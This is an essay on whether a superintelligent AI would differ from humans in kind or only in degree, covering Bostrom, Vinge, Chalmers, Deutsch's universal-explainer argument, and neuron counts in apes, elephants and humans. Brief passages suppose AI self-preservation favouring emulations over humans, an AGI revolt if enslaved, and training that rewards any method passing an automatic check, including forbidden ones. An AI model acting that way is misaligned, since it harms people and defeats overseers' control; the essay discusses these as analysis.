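# Whether a superintelligent AI would differ from humans in kind or only in degree, in its feelings and conduct

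## What it means to differ in degree or in kind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No existing system meets this definition. People disagree about how such a system would feel about humans and treat them. Some picture a faster and larger version of the human mind, so they expect its feelings and conduct to resemble ours. Others expect a different kind of mind, for which human experience is a poor guide. Still others regard both expectations as speculation.

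In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He used the question to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what the difference was, only that it looked profound. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak sort.

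The dog question is an appeal to intuition. If the answer is no, as Vinge evidently thought, then speed alone can't close the gap between at least one pair of minds. It doesn't follow that some possible mind stands to humans as humans stand to dogs, because people may have already crossed the only gap of that kind. Vinge's fuller text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), adds in an aside that a dog's mind might show something different if it were cleverly rewired and then sped up. So on his account the obstacle is the dog's wiring, and anyone able to change the wiring might remove it.

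### Faster, more numerous, better

Even weak superhumanity is strange. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds of outside time, and the dog's thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but the mind itself would experience three weeks as some 57,000 years.

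The factor of a million has some basis in hardware. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But a whole system gains much less speed than its individual neurons do if it needs a great many operations for each thought, or has to wait for an experiment to finish or a person to reply.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares these forms to three ways a baker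 can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide also suggests that the collective form may not be a separate way of being intelligent, since adding minds seems to be a means of getting things done faster or better.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had earlier excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book, however, includes an organisation if it is large and well coordinated enough to solve intellectual problems across many very general domains.

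The quality form corresponds to Vinge's strong superhumanity and is the hardest to describe, because humans would have to describe abilities they lack. Bostrom could describe only in general terms the problems it might solve where a loose collective fails. These problems have parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, and nobody can check a solution one step at a time. They might require concepts that present-day humans could not discover or use effectively. Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and speculated that philosophy progresses so slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it.

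The three forms may not remain distinct for long. According to *Superintelligence 5*, they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually produce the others. A sped-up human engineer with 57,000 years to work might design a mind of higher quality, though a sped-up dog presumably would not.

### Range, organisation and thresholds

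The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), defined superintelligence differently, as artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This appears to be a difference of degree, a long distance along a single scale, and Chalmers said he was assuming such a scale for simplicity. (He also assumed that speed is separate from intelligence, so a mind that only became faster would not count as more intelligent.) Yet most people would call the difference between a person and a mouse a difference of kind. They could mean at least three things by that.

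A difference in kind could mean a difference in the range of thoughts a mind can have. A mouse will not prove a theorem however long it lives. Vernor Vinge's question about whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight is also about range. Whether any mind could have a greater range than ours is disputed. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

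They could also mean *organisation*, the way a mind works inside. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that machines may have advantages of this kind, namely better computational architectures and learning algorithms. He called these advantages "qualitative", in quotation marks, and thought them harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory, and possibly more important. However, a mind organised differently need not have a wider range, since two very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. And sometimes people call a difference "qualitative" only because they have no unit for measuring it. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

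Or they could mean a *threshold*, where a small difference in quantity makes a large difference in effects. Chalmers suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. If he is right, a modest lead in ability could change the world drastically, even if the minds with and without that lead remained much alike.

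A single office job can show differences in organisation, range and outcome. Suppose a clerk must multiply 1,000 pairs of numbers in an eight-hour day for the office to keep a contract. If one clerk works with pencil and paper and another with a pocket calculator, their methods have almost nothing in common, so they differ in kind in organisation. They differ only in degree in range, because the first clerk can find every product the second can, given enough paper and time. Now suppose both clerks use pencil and paper. One takes 28 seconds for each product and finishes with a few minutes to spare, while the other takes 30 seconds and has done only 960 when the day ends. Both use the same method, but a difference in speed of about seven per cent decides whether the office keeps the contract.

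Range is the sense that matters most for forecasting, and it applies to feelings and motives as well as abilities. In the strict sense, two minds differ in kind when one has an ability, feeling or motive that the other could not gain from any amount of added speed, memory or time. A mind can have unfamiliar wiring or dramatic effects without differing in kind, though unfamiliar wiring may be a reason to suspect that it does.

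### Intelligence, feelings and conduct

Most definitions of intelligence treat it as separate from feeling. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave, so that doubts about machine consciousness cannot block his argument. Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. On either account, a system could be superintelligent and feel nothing.

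"Feeling" can mean a functional emotion or a felt one. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion does in a human, whether or not anything is felt. A *felt emotion* is consciously experienced. Someone who hears footsteps behind her on a dark street may have both. She attends to the sound, walks faster and becomes less willing to take a short cut through the park, and she also feels afraid. Researchers can look for functional emotions in a machine by altering a candidate state and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected, but there is no agreed test for felt ones. So the question of whether a superintelligence would resent people has a functional part, which bears on what the system would do, and a felt part, which bears more on what people would owe it.

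Conduct, meaning what a system does, is a separate question, because the same motive can produce different acts in different circumstances. Chalmers expects emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, to keep the basic values of the people they came from. One of those values is self-preservation. This ordinary human motive might lead an emulation to favour other emulations over biological humans, who would have good reason to fear such conduct.

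Since intelligence and motives can each differ in degree or in kind, there are four combinations, and it is possible to imagine a system for each:

- **Both differ in degree.** An emulated human brain runs a million times faster than the original. It reasons as its owner did and cares about the same things, some perhaps more strongly and some less.
- **Intelligence differs in degree, motives in kind.** A machine reasons just as a person does, only faster, but its builders gave it a desire for scientific progress and no concern whatever for human life. More time to think would not supply the concern. Chalmers says of a system with these values that we cannot expect humans to survive it in the long run.
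- **Intelligence differs in kind, motives in degree.** A woman acquires, through some future enhancement of her brain, concepts that no unenhanced person could grasp. She still loves her children and minds what her neighbours think of her.
- **Both differ in kind.** A machine thinks in concepts that humans could never form, and whatever moves it to act has no human counterpart. Chalmers concedes that an advanced AI might be so foreign that talk of its goals and desires stops being useful.

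None of these four descriptions contradicts itself, so an answer about intelligence does not by itself settle the answer about motives. How likely each combination is remains open, and the enhanced woman is perhaps the least secure of the four. Vinge imagined a mind that keeps growing in order to live forever, and asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it originally was, though he supposed it would still be everything the original was, "but vastly more". If his doubt is justified, a mind might lose a motive as its intelligence grows, even if nobody set out to remove it.

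Philosophers have long disagreed about whether rationality constrains a being's values. As Chalmers describes the dispute, David Hume held that a being could have arbitrary values however rational it was. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is a modern relative of Hume's view. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence would probably be benign, though it might also reject the values its makers gave it. Both conditions are contestable. A being might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's rationality might include morality by definition, in which case an intelligent machine could lack it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he could not be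 certain.

### How developers make a language model

Much of the measured evidence on these questions comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They fit awkwardly into Chalmers's division between human-based AI, which extends or emulates a human brain, and all other AI, because their machinery is not human but most of what they learn from is. A language model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, developers run it over an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of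 one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers do not program in the rules of grammar or a theory of human psychology. But the next line of an angry letter is easier to predict for a system that registers the writer's anger, so pretraining favours internal states that track human emotions.

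A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text in almost any voice, a nurse's or a swindler's. Developers then shape the character it presents and its skill at tasks in later stages called *post-training*. They typically begin with examples of the replies they want from an assistant, and adjust the model to make similar replies more probable. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring ones. Some of the scores reflect the preferences of human judges, or of another model applying written principles. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the makers of a learning system control its final state only indirectly, by choosing where it starts, how it learns and what they reward. An automatic check rewards any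 method that passes it, including one that appears nowhere in the human text and that the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

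## The argument that every general intelligence has the same range

David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster than we do and remember more, but it could not have thoughts that we are incapable of having. He includes feelings and morality in this shared range, so his argument also bears on how a superintelligence might treat people.

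### From universal computers to universal explainers

In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and Deutsch began with hardware. In the 1930s Alan Turing described idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, each following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can imitate any other such machine step by step if given a description of it. A person can also follow any such table of rules, in their head or on paper. Deutsch concludes that the brain is universal too, and that universal computers can differ only in speed and memory.

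People can extend both their speed of thought and their memory. Deutsch (2019) says in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to speed up our own thinking. He points out that people have been assisting their thought with technology since they invented writing and tallying.

That leaves software. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in his book that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable to us for ever, and Deutsch thinks believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the Greek gods. So he holds that people are universal explainers. Speaking to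 Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, he described this as the ability to get to any idea and criticise it. Evolution can reach a wing only through small changes, each of which the animal has to survive, whereas an engineer can propose a new kind of tailplane in one sentence and reject it before anyone builds it.

The claim about hardware rests on well-established theory, but it can't show that people can understand everything, because Deutsch also applies it to things that understand very little. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal as hardware and differ only in their programs. So by his own account, an ape lacks the right program. Rees could accept all this and still suppose that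 some alien has a program as far beyond ours as ours is beyond the ape's.

In a sense, we could run the alien's program ourselves. A clerk could carry out its instructions by hand, but he might fill a warehouse with correct symbols without ever grasping the idea they expressed. We could also install the program in our own heads and think with it. But Deutsch imagines doing the same to the ape, and by that standard apes and people don't differ in kind either.

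Deutsch's argument depends on the claim that the human program, unlike the ape's, can create for itself any understanding it lacks. He doesn't claim to have proved this. He told Patel that the solubility of all interesting problems is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that every particular claim that a problem is insoluble turns out to be a bad explanation, since anyone can say "perhaps that's impossible" about anything. This is a fair reply to easy scepticism, but it is a better reason to doubt any proposed limit than to believe that there are no limits.

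### Love, good and evil

Deutsch told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine capable of every type of human cognition, could in principle fall in love and be good or evil. In reply to the objection that love depends on a specialised part of the brain, which a machine would lack, he says that any such part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and by chemicals whose concentrations change. If a woman had lacked that part since birth, engineers could give her a device that computes which signals it would have sent and which chemicals it would have adjusted. The rest of her brain would then receive the same inputs as anyone else's, and Deutsch concludes that she could feel love.

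If the missing part affects the brain only through those signals and chemicals, the device would give her the functional emotion. Whether she would also feel the emotion is more contentious. The psychologist Steven Pinker pressed Deutsch on this in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker. Deutsch cited a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and said that the person wouldn't notice. Pinker answered that an outside observer wouldn't notice, but that for the person it might be like falling asleep. Deutsch called this dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical brain. Pinker thought that feeling might instead depend on the material the brain is made of, and doubted that anyone could ever settle the matter.

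A further difficulty arises even for functional love. Before the woman gets the device, she loves nobody, and more speed, memory or time would not change that. By the strict definition she differs in kind from her neighbours, though an operation could remove the difference. An AGI built without anything that functions as love would be in the same position. Deutsch's argument, if it succeeds, shows that its makers could add it.

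He does suspect that such capacities come as a package. In his book he noted that consciousness and related attributes seem to have arrived in humans in one jump, along with the ability to explain, and he tentatively assumed that none of them can exist without the others. In the Sana interview he said he would be very surprised if they proved independent, but that nobody can tell without a theory of general intelligence. He infers this from a single lineage, the human one. And attachment, at least as a functional state, doesn't seem to need explanation, since many animals that explain nothing care for their young. If so, it's hard to rule out a mind that can explain things but forms no attachments.

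### Is there a higher step?

On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod asked why people compare a superintelligence's view of humans to our view of ants. DragonGod suspected that the median human is qualitatively closer to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee, because evolution produced a "universal learner" somewhere between bees and people. An ant's brain may be a universal computer, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one. People can learn to compute anything computable, using a notebook or a laptop when a concept is too large for working memory. DragonGod thought there was no higher step beyond universal learning.

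The theory of computation does contain steps of this kind. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets balance in an expression of any length, because it loses count once more brackets are open than it has states. A Turing machine can keep count on its tape, so it is more powerful regardless of speed. In a follow-up, *Are Human Brains Universal?*, DragonGod used this contrast to explain the intuition that other minds might be more efficient than human brains without being more powerful.

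One reader objected that nothing finite is universal, which is strictly true. Every real brain and computer has limited memory, so some program is too big for each of them, and adding memory lets them do more. The usual answer is that we can make more memory when we need it. Deutsch told Walker that a laptop does exactly what a universal machine would do as long as it isn't running into its limits. This answer is good for calculation but less good for understanding, if understanding an idea means holding its parts in mind together, because notebooks only help with that up to a point.

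Another reader asked at what IQ universality begins, whether at 70, 80 or 90. A sharp boundary seems arbitrary, but if universality comes in degrees, some other mind might have more of it than we do. Patel put a similar challenge to Deutsch, citing a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all learn quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes, unless they had brain damage. Deutsch compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, and to relatives of his who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

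Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have IQ scores that correlate at 0.8, which suggests that something other than choice affects the scores. Deutsch answered that a correlation is not an explanation, and that the twins might be alike because adoptive parents respond alike to some trait that nobody has thought to measure. Patel's evidence does make it likely that people differ in how easily they learn, partly for genetic reasons, though it doesn't show that any of them has a fixed ceiling. But if Deutsch's defence treats every failure to learn as too little desire to learn, no failure could ever count against universality. Even if he is right, two universal minds can differ in practice as much as a quantum physicist and someone who can't total a deposit slip.

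A third reader asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants shortly before humans took over the world. One possible answer is that chimpanzees don't make arguments, and that the ability to make them is the step DragonGod had in mind. The question still has some force, because the most intelligent mind so far has no obvious way of seeing that there are levels above its own. In the follow-up, DragonGod replied that we should at least be able to describe a problem we couldn't solve, because human languages seem to be universal. A reader of the earlier question had already disputed this by analogy with arithmetic, where a notation that can write every whole number may still be unable to write a fraction.

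The follow-up also made a narrower claim, about the useful real-world problems that human civilisation, rather than any individual, could solve within the lifetime of the universe. DragonGod listed advantages that an AI might have within those limits, such as a larger working memory and better recall. The closest to a difference in kind was the ability to pursue a great many lines of reasoning at once, which might let a mind use abstractions that a single-threaded brain could not handle in a reasonable time.

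Several readers thought that all this missed the practical point, because an advantage can be overwhelming even if it is only quantitative. One imagined cutting a planner's error rate per step from 5 per cent to 0.000001 per cent. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds about six times in a thousand at the higher rate, while a million-step plan succeeds about 99 times in a hundred at the lower rate. The two planners could have the same range, but only one could reliably carry out long plans.

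### What can be computed and what can be afforded

Deutsch himself makes an exception for problems that require too much computation. He told Patel that many travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

A simpler problem shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a courier looks for a selection of parcels weighing exactly one tonne by trying every possible selection. Each parcel is either in or out, so each added parcel doubles the number of selections, and *n* parcels give 2ⁿ. The table gives the time needed to try them all.

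| Parcels | A person checking one selection a second | A computer checking a billion a second | A computer a million times faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 years | 1 second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 60 | 37 billion years | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 90 | 39 billion billion years | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

The person and both computers use the same method, and all three would find the answer given unlimited time. But with 60 parcels the person would need more than twice the present age of the universe, while the fastest computer would finish within a few hours. So two systems can have the same range in principle and still differ by more than any human could make up in a lifetime.

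The table also shows that a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more parcels, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. DragonGod expected many useful kinds of thinking to scale this way, and was therefore pessimistic about how much a superintelligence would gain from speed and memory. Pinker made a related point to Walker, that even chess has more possible states than our most powerful computer could ever consider.

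However, the courier could avoid trying every selection by dividing 60 parcels into two groups of 30, listing the roughly one billion possible weights for each group, sorting both lists, and looking for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to a tonne. With enough memory for the lists, the slower computer would finish in a minute or so instead of 37 years. Anyone can understand this trick once they hear it, as Deutsch would expect, but finding it is harder. A mind that regularly found such shortcuts centuries before we did would have the same range as us but be far beyond us in practice.

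Deutsch answers worries about an AI's superior hardware by saying that people can have the same hardware. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and the doubt seems right for present technology. A calculator multiplies faster than its owner, but the owner still has to read the answer and decide what to do about it. To keep up with a fast AGI, people would need technology that also speeds up their decisions, and they would need it before the AGI's lead had the effects people worry about.

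There are also reasons to expect that lead to be limited, though we can't tell from them how small it would be. Deutsch pointed out in the Sana interview that an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite will wait three years however fast she thinks. He told Naval that an AGI could not multiply freely, since each copy needs a computer to run on and somebody has to pay for it.

### From "could" to "would"

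Even if Deutsch is right about range and the practical gap is modest, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be kind to people, or cruel to them, because humans have been both. Deutsch himself wrote in his 2019 essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He told Patel that calling our self-destruction impossible would contradict the universality of the human mind, since a universal mind can make wrong choices.

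Minds with the same range may still think and behave very differently, and the essay itself gives an example. Deutsch believes that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as we do, but that almost none of them invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that their cultures trained children so thoroughly in obedience that as adults they could not even consider doing otherwise. He calls these people monstrously inhuman in the content of their thoughts. If he is right, we could hardly have predicted from our own lives how they lived, even though their minds had exactly our range.

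Deutsch bases his view of what an AGI would do, rather than what it could do, on a different claim, that people choose their motives. He thinks objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinking being creates and revises as it goes along. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations and only secondarily about turning them into actions.

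Pinker disagreed. Following Hume, he told Deutsch that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence (a view close to the orthogonality thesis), so a powerful computer would not necessarily mind being a slave unless somebody programmed it to want freedom. Deutsch replied that such a system would not be general. He argued that nobody in 1900 could have foreseen that the properties of the uranium atom would provide a way to generate abundant electricity, so a machine whose builders had prevented it from pursuing that line of thought would never have found nuclear power. Pinker granted that a problem-solver might need unlimited freedom of knowledge, but asked why it would need the same freedom in its goals. Deutsch said that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemical and solar power, and would need values it could change to choose well.

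The uranium example supports Pinker's distinction better than it supports Deutsch's conclusion. A machine could compare steam with solar power by a fixed standard, such as the cost of a unit of electricity, and still be free to think about uranium or anything else. Deutsch would probably say that any fixed standard eventually leads to a dead end. That may be true, but a machine that reached a dead end might fail instead of adopting better values. The freedom to revise one's goals also does not guarantee that the revisions will be improvements, by human standards or any others.

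Deutsch's argument about conduct relies on the growth of moral knowledge. He told Naval that all evils are due to lack of knowledge. People correct their moral errors as they correct their scientific ones, by criticising one another's ideas, and he credits the Enlightenment with discovering how a society can make criticism a tradition. An AGI would need to join such a society as a full member, with the same rights as a human being. Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, and told Walker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. If people enslaved AGIs instead, he would expect a revolt, which he considers the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe.

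Deutsch's forecast is conditional on how people treat AGIs. It rests on experience with human children, because we can't derive how a well-treated mind behaves from the theory of computation. But human children inherit more than a universal mind. Deutsch told Patel that our genes contain knowledge, and presumably some of it concerns other people. An AGI might have no such inheritance. He thinks creativity can override what genes supply, which is a reason to doubt that genes fix anyone's character, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the same character in a mind without them.

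Deutsch also says that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. If he is right, an AGI could be unpredictable because it is the same kind of mind as ours, and we might not be able to foresee a superintelligence's conduct from our own.

### Why Deutsch excludes present AI systems

Deutsch does not apply any of this to language models. In the Sana interview he said that they are very useful and that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them, but that their direction of development is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He told The Spectator Australia that AGI is nowhere near and that existing language models are not the way to reach it. His 2019 essay suggests why. Developers improve an AI by setting a testable objective and training the program to meet it, and Deutsch thinks that anyone who wants to create an AGI will have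 to give up that technique, because an AGI must be free to choose its own objectives.

In 2025 Deutsch said that the sign of progress would be a theory of what general intelligence is, and that it would not be found in a machine's behaviour. But The Decoder also reports that he would accept a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future model called GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it reached the solution, Deutsch would consider this convincing evidence of general intelligence. These two statements are hard to reconcile completely, though in both he wants an explanation and not just a good result.

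Deutsch excludes present systems from his argument, which limits the reassurance that some people might take from it. Patel asked him about a program that learned from financial history how to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch allowed that a narrow system might make some profit by arbitrage, but he said that most economic value comes from new ideas, such as the idea of a smartphone, and that only an AGI could have them. If so, any system that greatly outperformed people in virtually all domains would have to be a universal explainer, and his argument would cover it. If he is wrong, and developers can reach that level by training programs to meet objectives, the result would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but Deutsch's argument would give no reason to think that it shared our range of feelings or could take part in our moral criticism.

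## Whether growth in size has produced new kinds of ability in apes, humans and language models

If Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, nothing could surpass us the way we surpass apes. Bostrom thinks something could. In his 2014 book, he bases his argument on the claim that our species owes its dominant position to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack. Other animals have no complex structured language, make only simple tools if any, cannot plan far ahead, and have very limited abstract reasoning.

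Bostrom concludes that much of the gap between human and animal intelligence comes from the architecture of the human brain, which depends on genes that no other animal has. He doubts that animals merely lack computing power, because elephants and whales probably have more than we do. He also doubts that they merely lack numbers or cooperation. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies and chimpanzees have had intensive human training, yet neither reasons as we do. People in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, however, have most of the distinctively human abilities. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

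His other example is people who are generally capable but can't recognise a simple tune, or who have great trouble reading other people. These cases suggest that some abilities depend on specialised circuits, so a machine might have circuits for talents that no human has.

Bostrom concedes in a note that the hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they seem, because even an isolated band inherits language and knowledge from earlier generations. And as with Vinge's dog, a gap in ability below us doesn't show that there could be another above us.

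Charles Darwin considered the same gap in *The Descent of Man* (1871) but concluded that the difference between our minds and those of apes, however great, was one "of degree and not of kind". He imagined apes admitting that they had never thought of expressing definite ideas by definite sounds, and that they could not comprehend disinterested love for all living creatures. But he found love, memory, curiosity, imitation and reason in other animals, at least in rudimentary form. He also pointed out that nobody can say at what age a baby becomes capable of abstract thought.

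The example of the baby shows that Darwin and Bostrom are partly talking about different things. A continuous series of small changes connects a newborn to an adult, and our ape-like ancestors to us, but the individuals at either end can still have very different abilities. The important question for a superintelligence is what changed along the way. If our ancestors gained only more of what apes already have, our advantage is one of degree by the strict definition, even though it includes physics and poetry.

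### An enlarged primate brain

To compare human brains with those of other animals, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues break brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples, and work out how many belong to neurons. As Herculano-Houzel explains in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the number of neurons depends on the kind of animal as well as the size of its brain. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates the exponent is close to 1, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about 11 times as much.

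She used these rules to calculate what a rodent or primate brain the size of a human's would contain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) later reported a count of the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant.

| Brain | Mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent brain of human size (calculated) | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion |
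| Primate brain of human size (calculated) | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human brain | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant brain | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size would be expected to have. The extra tissue also doesn't seem to have gone disproportionately to the areas used for planning and abstract thought. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports a later study, directed by Herculano-Houzel, in which the prefrontal region had the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates.

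The human figure is less certain than the table suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion neurons. For the cortex alone, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, each with wide variation between individuals. At 61 billion, we would have a third fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, but still five times as many as the rodent rule predicts.

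Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. An elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons. If thinking depends on cortical neurons, we have more of the relevant hardware, and Bostrom can't use elephants to show that architecture matters more than the quantity of computing power.

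However, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum. By that measure the elephant ranks far above humans. They settled on the cortex alone after seeing this result, which makes the elephant a weaker test of their theory than if they had named the cortex in advance. Also, Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has some 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. They counted cells in thin slices of tissue, and their method may not be fully comparable with Herculano-Houzel's. But if their estimate is even roughly right, something besides the number of cortical neurons separates us from pilot whales, and Bostrom's appeal to architecture regains some support.

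The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against Bostrom that elephants' larger brains don't make them superintelligent relative to mice, so a machine with more hardware than ours might not overpower us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that a machine could have advantages far larger than any found among mammals, such as a million-fold gain in speed. MIRI added that evolution would have had great difficulty producing such advantages, so their absence in nature is little evidence against them. This is a reasonable answer to Davis, but if brains in nature are a poor guide to what engineers could build, then the distance between a chimpanzee and a person is also a poor guide to the distance between a person and a machine.

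### Where a threshold might lie

A gorilla's brain has about three times as many neurons as a baboon's, and a human's has about three times as many as a gorilla's. Only the second tripling led to algebra and science, which would be hard to explain if ability rose in proportion to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability grows much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be thresholds at which new kinds of processing become possible. This fits the facts, but she had no independent evidence of where a threshold might lie.

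Her later figures show that the number of neurons can't fully explain differences in ability. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she predicted 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, yet wild chimpanzees use tools far more than gorillas do. From the size of fossil skulls, she and a colleague estimated 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and for *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, which is within the range of people alive today. Brains with as many neurons as ours therefore existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote.

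The same chapter suggests that other apes never grew such brains because they could not get enough energy from food. A billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses roughly 516, a quarter of the body's total. An ape living on raw plants would struggle to find that much extra food, and cooking may have let our ancestors get enough. If so, the size of the human brain reflects how much energy our ancestors could get from food. There is no reason to think that this size is near a natural limit on intelligence, and a data centre can draw far more power than any ape.

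### What apes and small children can do

Behaviour gives a more direct comparison than neurons. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, using a pointing finger as a clue, and copying a solution they had just watched.

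On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both scored about 68 per cent, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both species of ape about half that. If small children simply had more general intelligence than chimpanzees, they should have led on both sets of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later allow children to acquire their other skills.

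In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) argued that the comparison was unfair. Human experimenters tested all three species, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also had a parent nearby, while the apes faced a stranger through a barrier. These handicaps should matter most on the social tasks, so they could have produced much of the gap that Herrmann and colleagues found. The equal scores on the physical tasks are harder to dismiss, but they apply only to toddlers. Children soon outperform chimpanzees as they get older, and a single test at two and a half can't show how much of that improvement comes from a maturing brain and how much from three or four more years of talk.

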